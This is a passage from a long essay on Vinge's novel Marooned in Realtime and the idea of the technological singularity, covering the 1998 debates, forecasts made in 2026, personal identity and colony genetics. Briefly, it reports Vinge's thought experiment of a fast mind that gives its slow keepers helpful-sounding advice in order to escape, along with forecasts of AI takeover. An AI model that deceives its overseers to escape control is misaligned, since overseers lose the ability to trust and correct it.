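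The Robinsons are prepared to wait longer than anyone. Tammy says her father expects every old mystery, including this one, to be solved at the end of the universe, where all thinking beings will meet. If humanity transcended and is still alive, it ought to be there. Della asks what the family will do if the universe runs down and dies. Tammy answers that they may find a way to change that. If they can't, she says, they will at least have seen everything, and they will raise a glass to all the people who went before them.

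## Why the disappearance is unexplained, and whether it could be explained

The Robinsons expect that at the end of the universe they will learn what happened to humanity. Vinge chose not to tell his readers, even at the end of the novel, for a reason that goes back to a rejection letter he received as a young writer.

### The story nobody could write

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a high school senior, according to Hugo Club's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). *Analog* printed it in 1966. Its main character is a chimpanzee with a computer boosting his intelligence. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity*, Vinge first planned to write about a man with the same advantage, but his younger sister persuaded him to use the chimpanzee.

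Vinge later tried a story about an amplified human and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell's reply began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and *Vinge law* reproduces the passage.

The difficulty is practical, because an author who wants to show a genius solving a problem has to supply the solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, turned this into a rule, which he calls Vinge's Law, that no character can be much smarter than the author. He allows authors to cheat a little by planting whatever the character will need in an earlier chapter, choosing only puzzles that the character can solve, or simply deciding that a clever-looking plan works. The science fiction writer Larry Niven noted that an author can also spend months on a puzzle that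 a character solves in seconds. This makes the character's mind faster but not deeper, so it shows only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity.

*If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025), a post on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, disputes Campbell's verdict. It points out that writers had long been attempting superhumans, and that Campbell's own magazine was full of stories about psychic powers in the 1950s. These are weak counterexamples, because a telepath is an ordinary person with an extra sense, and readers can easily follow her. The post's remark about dogs is a better objection. A dog has no idea what its owner is doing with a book, but it understands a good deal about the owner and may notice things the owner has missed. Campbell's rule makes it very hard to write from a superhuman's point of view, but a writer can still describe one from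 outside.

Vinge concluded from the letter that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that a senile superman would also work. In *Marooned in Realtime* he keeps them offstage, and the high-techs are as close as he comes to showing one. Marta can steer half a dozen aircraft with her eyes shut, but grief, fear, ambition or boredom drives her and the other high-techs, and Wil recognizes all of these motives.

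### How the singularity got its name

Vinge told Blaschke that he first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that the other panelists included the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. Vinge told the audience that human-level AI would shake the world, but that whatever followed superhuman AI would be fundamentally unintelligible. He thought the name was his only contribution that day that made much difference, because the ideas had been around since the 1950s.

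The earliest printed example in the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity* comes from a column Vinge wrote for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He added that this prospect already troubled some science fiction writers, because it made a realistic interstellar future impossible to write. He thought a story set more than a century ahead would need "a nuclear war in between" to keep its world intelligible.

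Sixteen months later, *Analog* began serializing *The Peace War*. The novel's war, plagues and ban on technical progress help explain why a writer who expected superhuman intelligence soon could delay its arrival until the twenty-third century in his fiction.

The novel also has an afterword, which Author Wars' *Afterword (Marooned in Realtime)* lists in the Bluejay hardcover, the Baen paperback and Tor's ebook. The BookWyrm reader reports that in it Vinge doubted a real singularity would end so cleanly, so the disappearance is complete more because the story needed it than because he expected it. A more realistic singularity might have left a few million stragglers, whose descendants Wil could have interviewed.

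The character who finds "Extinction" absurd describes the singularity as a place where extrapolation fails and people need new models. Vinge defined it in almost the same words in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a year after the novel, so the character was speaking for him on at least this point.

Vinge later found that he had not been the first to use the word "singularity". His 1993 essay quotes the mathematician Stan Ulam, who recalled in 1958 a conversation with fellow mathematician John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, which would eventually go too far for anyone to foresee the result. In Vinge's own version, the difficulty comes from the creation of something smarter than people. The difference would matter to the survivors. Wil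 could catch up by studying if the twenty-third century was merely very advanced, but he might never understand it if its people had become a different kind of mind.

By 1993, Vinge described the problem as "an opaque wall across the future". Writers could once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. Even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a posthuman age.

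### The black hole and the goldfish

According to general relativity, a black hole has a singularity at its center, where the equations stop giving usable answers. The event horizon is a boundary around the singularity, and no light or other signal can escape from inside it. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon would be about three kilometers from the center. People often confuse the singularity with the horizon. A summary in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* describes Vinge as comparing the coming change to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", but the edge is the event horizon.

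In Vinge's comparison, the singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and the horizon is the limit of what people living before that arrival can foresee. In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge agreed that the name's greatest weakness was probably its false suggestion that something becomes infinite.

A traveler falling into our Galaxy's central black hole, which has the mass of about four million Suns, would notice nothing special as she crossed the horizon, up to a minute before she reached the singularity. People who amplified their own intelligence step by step might also have noticed no crossing. A friend of Vinge's in robotics told him that the future would not be unintelligible to someone who was "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that it would be unintelligible only to people like you and me. If so, the horizon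 is in a different place for each observer. Blumenthal, who left late, could presumably understand more of what was happening than Wil could have.

From outside a black hole, physicists can measure its mass, its spin and in principle its electric charge, and they can predict how a star will orbit it without knowing anything about the interior. Vinge himself notes that only a few types of information come out. The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than "nothing can be known".

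In another comparison, Vinge says that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, Twain would understand our world after a day or two of explanation and would probably enjoy himself, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Twain could catch up with every invention so far, however surprising its consequences were. Vinge expects superhuman intelligence to put us in the position of the goldfish.

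Wil does about as well as Twain would. The high-techs' equipment is far ahead of anything he knew, but he soon learns what it does and how a murderer could misuse it. His success shows that progress was still explainable when the high-techs left, but not whether it remained so in the decades after that.

### Skipping the event

Vinge told Blaschke that hard science fiction writers often use a device, such as a huge disaster or a law of nature, to keep superhuman minds offstage so that they can still write about "human-size characters". In his later space novels, superhuman intelligence is impossible in some parts of the galaxy, which he calls a magical assumption. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* describes the bobble novels as solving the same problem by dividing the world in time rather than in space.

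The division works because bobbles carry a few hundred unamplified people past the twenty-third century, while everyone who might have changed disappears. The survivors' technology stays roughly where it was in 2200, since three hundred people with failing equipment can't carry on a civilization's research, so no second singularity can interrupt the plot. Vinge had written in *Omni* that realistic stories could hardly be set even a century ahead, but this method let him set one fifty million years ahead, with people who quarrel over elections and borders.

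This still doesn't explain why Vinge couldn't give the answer in the end. If humanity transcended, he would have had to describe what it became, which is more or less the story Campbell said nobody could write. But if aliens or a plague killed everyone, he could have explained it in a paragraph.

Vinge's silence about the cause is weak evidence for transcendence, because he could have revealed a massacre if he had one in mind. Only the reader can use this evidence, since Wil is a character in the novel. It is weak because Vinge had another good reason not to explain the disappearance. The survivors' arguments would be much less interesting if the reader knew who was right.

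### Moves, goals and outcomes

The claim that nobody can know anything past the horizon combines three claims that are easy to confuse: that we can't predict what a greater mind will do, that we can't understand what it wants, and that we can't say how things will turn out. Each can be true or false independently of the others.

A weaker chess player can predict that a stronger opponent will win without being able to predict all of the opponent's moves. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play just as well by making those moves.

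The rating system that chess players use puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91 percent, and a lead of 800 points gives 99 percent. A spectator who guesses each of the winner's moves correctly half the time has about a one in a trillion chance of getting forty moves all right. As the gap in skill grows, the spectator becomes surer of the result but worse at guessing the moves.

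This works because the rules of chess fix the goal. A spectator who didn't know what Deep Blue was trying to do could be confident that it would succeed and still predict very little, because any final position on the board could count as success. The speech about the twenty-third century has the same problem, because it describes people with nearly unlimited power but goals we can't understand.

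Vinge later partly gave up even the claim about power. In 1998 he recalled having written somewhere, either in his own voice or a character's, that after a singularity people could attain any goal a human could state and objectively measure. The physicist Michael Nielsen had offered examples of clear goals that would stay out of reach, and Vinge thought the examples were good.

How much an ordinary person could understand also depends on whether the greater mind is weakly or strongly superhuman. A weakly superhuman mind is unpredictable mainly because people have no time to keep up with it. In his 1993 essay, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, the prisoner would surely find some helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters,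 so they could hardly react. But if the prisoner kept notes, the masters could read them afterward and understand everything, including the wish to get out.

Strong superhumanity is harder to define. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would ever reach a human insight. He expects that strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves. This is a reason to think their goals would be obscure as well as their methods. It is clear who wants something when Wil wants it, but if two minds merge for an afternoon to solve a problem and then divide along different lines, questions such as what each of them wants may not have good answers.

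Even so, some outcomes are useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread into space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He could predict this without knowing its plans, since nearly any large project goes better with more energy and raw material. In the novel, fifty million years have passed, and nobody has used even the Earth. Either Bostrom was wrong about what such minds do, or no such mind lasted for long. Chanson could use this as an argument, but someone who believed that nothing can be known about greater minds would have to dismiss it.

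### Three ideas under one name

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing several theories together into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools, each with a core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Bold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than our intuitions suggest | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date inventions in advance |
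| Event horizon | Minds greater than ours will make the future different in kind | The future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The process runs away and quickly reaches superintelligence |

Yudkowsky names Kurzweil among the advocates of accelerating change, Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon, and I. J. Good and himself as advocates of the intelligence explosion. The three schools' core claims support one another, but their bold claims conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither speed up the curve nor do anything unexpected.

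The speaker in the novel combines all three and also gives a date for when understanding fails. A smooth curve could give such a date only if the runaway improvement in the middle of the argument did not change the curve.

Yudkowsky considers the event horizon the original meaning of "Singularity". That is correct for Vinge's usage, but von Neumann's remark, as Vinge reads it, is closer to accelerating change.

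### The critics of 1998

In 1998 Robin Hanson, who had proposed the Great Filter, organized a debate to test Vinge's idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered each one, and an open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were enthusiastic about life extension and similar projects.

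The most frequent complaint was about unknowability, though Vinge had expected the usual doubts about whether machines could ever think. Hanson argued that the goldfish is a misleading comparison, because a goldfish can't understand anything abstract, whereas humans have language and logic and can understand almost anything that someone explains in enough detail. On this view, intelligence has one big step, to general reasoning, which humans have already taken, rather than a series of levels that are each incomprehensible to the one below.

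This is a strong objection, but "in enough detail" could mean more detail than a person can take in. Suppose a full explanation of the twenty-third century ran to a billion pages. At a page a minute, eight hours a day, Wil would need about 5,700 years to read it. Della Lu, who has lived nine thousand years, would have had time, but she might forget the beginning before she reached the end, and so follow each step without understanding the whole.

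Bostrom objected that believing Vinge would leave people no reason to try to influence the outcome, because if nothing on the far side can be known, nobody can tell which present actions would lead to a better result. He also thought that people might influence what happened by choosing the values of the minds they built. In the open discussion, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) took a middle position. He wrote that our successors might be as far above us as we are above ants, but that ants manage to predict some of what people do.

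Vinge conceded more than his reputation would suggest. He reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He still leaned intuitively toward the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

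Vinge also sketched a superhuman that people could partly understand. In humans, self-awareness is probably a small part of what the mind does, and the rest is unconscious. A superhuman's self-awareness might not be much deeper than a person's, but it would be supported by vastly better unconscious processing. To others, it would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. We could ask it what it wanted and understand the reply, though we couldn't check how it had arrived at its plans.

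In *Singularity* (1998), Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. They still disagreed about speed. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become hard to imagine within a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years without brains getting any faster, and that computers had sped up enormously over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress.

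The debate ended in some exasperation. Lorrey (1998), in *Re*, quotes a message in which Hanson gives up and concludes that Vinge seems to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." This is not quite fair, because Vinge also had a view about how quickly and by what route this would happen. But five years later he again told Blaschke that the world after the singularity would be "intrinsically unknowable", so the concessions had not changed how he described the idea in public.

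### If it has already happened

Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, recalled that someone in the audience at the 1982 meeting suggested that one version of the singularity had happened centuries ago. This version treats people and their machines together as a single large organism. Twelve years after the debate, a related argument came from Cosma Shalizi, a statistician whom Hanson had invited to take part but who was not among the thirteen. His *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution. He counted markets and bureaucracies, which he saw as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, among the results of that period.

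If he is right, people can pass a horizon and explain it afterward. Nobody in 1750 could have predicted the telegraph or the income tax, but historians now describe how both came about. By Vinge's test, however, the industrial revolution is like the Mark Twain case, since Twain lived through much of it and understood it well enough to satirize it. Shalizi's markets are closer to the goldfish case, since no trader understands everything that a price reflects. But Shalizi says that these systems are not intelligent as people are, so they don't show what would happen if something smarter than people had purposes of its own.

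The novel is still a useful example because it separates predicting an event from explaining it later. The usual argument for an opaque wall across the future concerns what people before it can predict. Wil Brierson lives after it, so he only has to find out what happened in the twenty-third century.

### What Wil could be told

If someone who knew the truth came back to the colony and answered questions, they might be able to tell Wil briefly and clearly where everyone went, even if the reason meant nothing to him. He might be like a dog whose family has moved abroad for a job. The dog could learn from the empty house that they had packed and driven off rather than died there, but it could never understand the job.

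A human might understand part of the reason for the disappearance. Vinge suggested in 1998 that superintelligences might prefer different real estate from humans, such as the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck where we live, which makes it hard to explain a completely empty Earth this way.

If humanity was destroyed, Vinge's argument does not rule out Wil understanding how, perhaps even if a singularity was involved. Vinge imagined two countries racing to build military superintelligence. Each would be convinced that the first to succeed would win for good, and would spy on the other with increasingly good equipment. In the final hours, both would take enormous risks. He thought this might be a real extinction event. In that case, Chanson's opponents would be right that a singularity was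 under way, Raines would be right that humanity destroyed itself, and Wil could understand what happened without amplified intelligence.

In the same exchange, Vinge also told David Brin that if intelligence tends to kill its owners, this would explain the Fermi paradox better than the singularity does. The remark is odd from an author who had sent Della Lu across the Galaxy to find two vanished civilizations, and it gives some reason to doubt that transcendence was his settled answer.

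The survivors therefore lack evidence, which a single good witness might supply, and they may also be unable to understand one of the possible answers. The second problem arises only if humanity became strongly superhuman, and even then the survivors would have more trouble understanding why people disappeared than what happened to them.

### The forecasts of 2026

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge gave dates to avoid the same criticism, so anyone can check his prediction. As of December 2026, about four years of his window remain.

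The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to describe the approach in detail. Its scenario *AI 2027* covers 2025 through 2027 and includes many numerical predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared those for 2025 with what had happened. Measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 percent.

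The group's forecasts then moved the other way. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

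The large revision came on November 10. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of their scenario. They all now expected an AI that outdoes the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. By this they meant that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at only 50 percent. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts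 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

If these forecasts are right, Vinge's dates will hold with a year or two to spare. Recent experience gives some reason to take the forecasts seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of predictions and found that nearly everyone, Todd included, had expected too little. The METR estimate also bears on Hanson's complaint that faster computers had not produced faster progress. At one company and in one field, machines now seem to be speeding up the work of improving machines, though this is a much narrower measure than the growth of the world economy, the kind Hanson had in mind.

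None of this contradicts the idea of a horizon, because Vinge never thought the approach was hidden. In 1998 he listed symptoms to watch for, including lasting technological unemployment and engineers giving up deterministic methods for ones closer to biology. The neural networks behind current AI, which engineers train rather than program line by line, fit the second description well. The AI Futures Project's milestones also fall on the near side of the horizon. The project defines them by whom a company would dismiss, so applying them doesn't require knowing what the AI researchers would discover. A twofold speedup can likewise be measured from outside, as the mass of a black hole can.

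Some forecasts do reach further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months and has called for a pause, though Mowshowitz notes that many are skeptical. A takeover forecast, like the prediction that Deep Blue will win, requires a judgment that the AI would be more capable and that its aims would conflict with ours, but no knowledge of how it would proceed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses problems that people would face during and after an intelligence explosion, from new weapons to the rights of digital beings, but it also includes dangers from technologies "we haven't yet concretely anticipated".

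A correct forecast of this kind would refute the claim that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Nobody can score such a forecast yet, because the predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded all concern AI that people still understand well enough to measure. A correct takeover forecast also would not show what the AIs meant to do with the world.

Marta Korolev's forecast in the novel had the same limits. She knew that travelers would need rescuing and brought what they would need, but she did not predict where everyone else would be.

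## Whether the vanished people survived, and what those left behind should do

Critics who think humanity transcended tend to see this as a happy outcome. Raulerson's *Introduction* describes a rise to a "higher order of existence", and Stephens compares it to shedding the material world "like dead skin". Neither phrase comes from the novel, where the speaker says only that people would still have had goals and been striving, in ways we couldn't understand. It is unclear whether a person who changed that much would have survived the change.

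### Growing into someone else

In his 1993 essay, Vinge asks what people should want if they could shape the singularity as they liked. His best hope is that humans become their own successors and live as long as the universe can be made to last. But he argues that a mind with a fixed capacity will run out of new thoughts, and after a few thousand years will look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To go on living, it has to grow, and Vinge wonders how much "fellow-feeling" it could have for the person it used to be after growing so much. He answers that the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more.

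Vinge came back to the problem in his interview with Lightspeed. He said that most people feel they are the same person they were at five and sympathize with that child, but that it is harder to feel this way about the zygote, the single fertilized cell they grew from. He was sure he understood his zygote as well as it had ever understood itself, but he doubted that it understood him. If growth continues far enough, the original person becomes a smaller and smaller part of the result. Vinge was all for longer lives and didn't mean this as pessimism.

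If each improvement preserves 90 percent of what a person remembers and cares about, dilution leaves 35 percent after ten improvements and about half a percent after fifty, though no single step is worse than an eventful decade of ordinary life. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's terms, the person at the end is psychologically continuous with the person at the start, because an unbroken chain of small changes links them, but the two are hardly connected, because they share almost nothing directly.

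Imagine an engineer named Ruth who is forty in 2240. Her brother is in a bobble due to burst in 2465. She improves her memory, then links her mind to better and better machines. By 2250 nobody who left in 2200 could follow her work. By 2260 she shares memories with thousands of other people and no longer needs a planet.

Someone who thinks Ruth survived can point out that there was no moment when she died. At each stage she remembered the one before and chose the next. The alternative was to stay as she was, which she couldn't have done forever if Vinge is right about the tape loop.

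The opposing view is that the being of 2260 is a successor with alien goals, even though it grew out of a human. Suppose a stranger had killed Ruth in 2240 and used a recording of her memories to build exactly the same being. Almost everyone would call that murder. On this view, gradual change only hides the loss, since it produces the same being. Someone who thinks Ruth survived has to reply that how the being came about matters, because Ruth chose each step of the gradual change, whereas the stranger ended her life.

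The zygote comparison makes growth look more harmless than it is, because a zygote wants nothing and so loses nothing it cared about by turning into Vernor Vinge. Ruth, however, wants to see her brother again. The five-year-old is a fairer comparison, and it still partly supports Vinge. A child may want to drive a fire engine and live with her mother forever, and nobody mourns her when she grows up and does neither. But the grown woman can usually remember why she wanted those things, and she probably still loves her mother.

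A practical test, then, is whether the later being still cares about the people Ruth cared about. Wil's family, who were ordinary humans, passed this test when they bobbled presents for him. Someone with the powers of 2260 could have left a letter in a bobble with no effort, but nobody met the Dasguptas in 2465, and the survivors don't seem to have found any letters. Looters may have taken them, as they took Wil's presents, and some may be in bobbles that haven't burst. If there never were any, the people of 2260 cared less about their relatives than the Briersons had, and Ruth's brother would have lost her even if she had survived by her own standards.

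Vinge also offers the consolation that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost, even if selves become fluid. In 1996 he compared the minds of the future to bacteria, which trade genes so freely that even the losers of a competition contribute to later solutions. This will comfort only some people, because preserving someone's thoughts, as a library does for a dead author, does not give her family back the person they miss.

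I. J. Good's argument about ever more intelligent machines doesn't help here, because it concerns ability, not affection. Whether "they transcended" is good news depends on what people kept as their abilities grew, and the speaker in the novel says we couldn't understand that.

### The people who said no

Some of Ruth's neighbors would not have wanted any of this. Vinge hoped they would be treated kindly, even to the point of being allowed to seem "masters of godlike slaves". He also cited a rule of Good's, which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior gains by following it.

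Other writers have left many people behind. In Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross's comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a billion humans remain after what the reviewer for Michigan Public (2012) calls "the Big Upload", whereas nobody remains in *Marooned in Realtime*. Perhaps everyone agreed to the change, though it is hard to think of anything else that everyone has agreed to. Or perhaps the successors changed or removed the people who refused, for whom transcendence would have been closer to kidnapping or death than to growth. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, since minds equal to ours might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but processing signals.

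A less sinister explanation is that a few thousand refusers remained, scattered over the planet with machines they couldn't repair. They might have dwindled away in the two centuries before the Dasguptas arrived, as several colonies of travelers later did. In that case nobody killed them, but nobody with godlike powers helped them either. I don't see how everyone who refused could have been treated well and left on Earth if the disappearance was complete. They could have been resettled somewhere pleasant, but then somebody else decided that they couldn't stay home.

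### Settling, traveling on or living apart

What the survivors should do depends partly on what they think happened to people like Ruth. Yelén and Marta Korolev want to gather enough people to rebuild civilization and eventually reach a singularity of their own. Their plan gives the colony's descendants a chance to follow Ruth if she survived, but if she didn't, those descendants will live pleasantly for a time and then die out too.

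The descendants could in principle stop short of a singularity, but Vinge doubted that anyone can. He argued in 1993 that advances in automation give such an advantage in business, war and even art that banning them only ensures that somebody else makes them first. The same rivalry could arise in this colony of three hundred, which already has two governments, each with its own army, on opposite shores of the same sea.

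The singularity is a distant goal in any case. If every couple raised four children, the population would double each generation, and three hundred people would need 25 doublings to reach ten billion. At 25 years a generation, that would take a little over six centuries. Yelén could expect to live that long with her medicine.

The Robinsons would rather keep traveling into the future, like tourists, as a reader on Goodreads puts it. Tor Publishing Group presents whether to settle or travel on as the colony's main quarrel. Stoddard recalls a scene that shows the appeal of travel, in which an apparently young woman, evidently Tammy Robinson, complains of feeling trapped in a world where the landscape and the animals never visibly change. But a family that leaves takes its skills and genes along, and every recruit it wins makes the colony less likely to last. Travelers also risk repeating their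 original mistake. If the colony reaches a singularity while the Robinsons are in stasis, they will come out to another empty Earth and know no more than they do now.

Monica Raines wants to live apart and watch the animals, and the others lose little by this except her presence. President Fraley and the Peacers want to settle, but under their old governments. Even the town's name is in dispute. In the opening chapter of the German edition, Vinge explains that the official name is Korolev, but the New Mexicans want New Albuquerque, optimists prefer Second Chance, and pessimists prefer Last Chance. The low-techs are proud too, and *Murder in deep time* quotes their slogan, "Lo Tech don't mean no Tech."

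Stoddard points out that the survivors are too few and too disorganized to form any particular type of society. This weakens the case for Fraley's state, which has a president and generals but only a hundred people. It also weakens the case against the Korolevs, because an election would not change who holds power when three hundred people depend on one household's machines.

### How many people are enough

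The Korolevs laid out their town for thousands, knowing that earlier colonies had died for lack of people. Even with the Peacers, their colony will be barely large enough to survive.

The limit is largely genetic. A small group carries only a sample of humanity's gene variants, and it loses more by chance in every generation. Each person has two copies of most genes, so if a variant makes up a fraction p of all copies of its gene in the old population, the chance that N unrelated founders all lack it is (1 − p)^(2N). Geneticists measure diversity by how often two copies drawn at random differ. A population that stays at N breeding adults keeps a fraction (1 − 1/(2N))^t of that diversity after t generations.

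| Colony | People | Chance of lacking a variant with p = 0.5% | Diversity lost in ten generations without growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Peacers join | 200 | 13% | 2.5% |
| With the Peacers | 300 | 5% | 1.7% |
| After the battle | 150 | 22% | 3.3% |

The table understates the losses because it treats everyone as an unrelated adult who will have children. If only a third of them do, the losses in the last column roughly triple. Even so, nothing dramatic happens at three hundred. A common rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep its diversity in the long term. The Korolevs' figure falls between the two, and presumably allows for colonists who leave, quarrel or don't want children. The formula also shows that most of the loss comes from staying small, so growing quickly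 at the start matters more than having a few extra founders.

The Peacers' decision to live across the sea would threaten the plan if the two groups never intermarried, because they would then be two small populations. A few marriages between them would be enough to prevent this, so Fraley would only have to accept an occasional Peacer marrying into his group. Conservation biologists often aim for about one migrant per generation between separated groups, which keeps them from drifting far apart genetically.

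By the same arithmetic, losing half of humanity in the battle sets the colony back one doubling, or about 25 years, if the survivors have children quickly. The zygotes Wil takes from Genet add genetic diversity, because each carries genes from two people outside the colony. They also help the population recover, because the birthing equipment can produce children faster than the colony's women could bear them.

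The damaged machines may be harder to replace. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge was fairly optimistic about rebuilding after a collapse. Unlike their ancestors, people would know that technology was possible, and ruined cities would be richer sources of metal than most natural ores. He had come to agree with the novelist David Weber that parts of the Earth might return to a nineteenth-century level within one lifetime, although the population would take much longer to recover. Wil's neighbors have the knowledge, but fifty million years of geology have destroyed the ruined cities. At the end of the novel, they have a real chance of rebuilding, but no guarantee. They could still split up, or decide against a singularity when their descendants come close to one.

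### The rapture of the nerds

Some Protestants believe in a Rapture, in which God will lift true believers bodily into heaven and leave everyone else behind. Skeptics call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", meaning that it is religious salvation described in technical terms. Vinge's novel seems open to this criticism, because it has empty houses and a handful of people left behind, one of whom thinks God caused the disappearance.

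Vinge's essay discusses immortality, imagines a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and ends by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it outgrows our comprehension. Stephens traces part of the idea to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit paleontologist who expected human intelligence to evolve toward an "Omega Point" resembling the mind of God. Stephens adds that most enthusiasts think of themselves as secular. But Vinge acknowledged to David Brin in 1998 that he was probably drawn to the subject by a hope that reasoning about technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs."

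Critics also read the idea politically. Raulerson thinks the novel's dismissal of nuclear war reflects Vinge's faith in humanity's "civilizing impulse". This reading has some merit, but Vinge shows less faith in that impulse when he has one frightened archaeologist kill half of the remaining human race in a day.

Stephens reads the singularity as a projection of late capitalism, whose financial instruments already seem to act with an inhuman will of their own. Stephens also compares it to classical Marxism, in which history moves through stages toward a final utopia. Libertarians found a third meaning in the novel and gave it their 1987 award, which came with a gold coin bearing the economist Friedrich Hayek's portrait. The newsletter Prometheus (1987) reported that Vinge had written it to explore what science and creativity might do "unhampered by totalitarianism". Since the story suits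 capitalists, Marxists and libertarians equally well, it probably wasn't shaped by any one of these ideologies. People can also be right about something they believe for political or religious reasons, so these resemblances aren't evidence for or against the possibility of a singularity.

Stephens makes a stronger case when he objects to treating the singularity as inevitable. Vinge himself warned in 1998 that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true. But in 1993 he had written that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", so the criticism applies to him too.

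In 2003, Blaschke asked Vinge how the established faiths would cope with the singularity. Vinge replied that he would just as soon it had no effect on them. Until it happened, he said, working it into religion would only dress up religious claims, and "Religious claims do not need new clothing." His answer shows what he intended, but a writer can reproduce a religious pattern without meaning to.

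The novel itself is a better reply. The Rapture comforts people who expect to be taken, but Vinge's novel follows people who were left behind. Nobody judged them, and they missed the event because of a kidnapping, an investment scheme or a badly set machine. The German edition is dedicated to all who are stranded without hope of rescue. On the first page, Wil walks along the inland sea and can almost pretend that it is Lake Michigan, and that Virginia and the children are waiting by the campfire to tease him for going off alone, until he sees monkeys playing at the water's edge.

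## Earlier fiction, the claim to be first, and the novel's influence

Vinge was not the first to write about ordinary people left behind by a great change, but critics credit *Marooned in Realtime* with being the first to take up the Singularity. In *Murder in deep time*, Walton says it "introduces the idea of the Singularity", and Stephens calls it "the first work of SF explicitly devoted to the technological Singularity". Both claims are too broad, though a narrower one holds up.

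### Children, cells and farmhands

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens called the Overlords take charge of the Earth and end war. After several generations of comfort, the children develop mental powers, lose interest in their parents and begin to merge into a cosmic mind, the Overmind. The adults have no more children and die out. The last adult, Jan Rodricks, returns from a trip to the Overlords' home world and describes the Earth's final hours to the departing Overlords until the planet dissolves under him.

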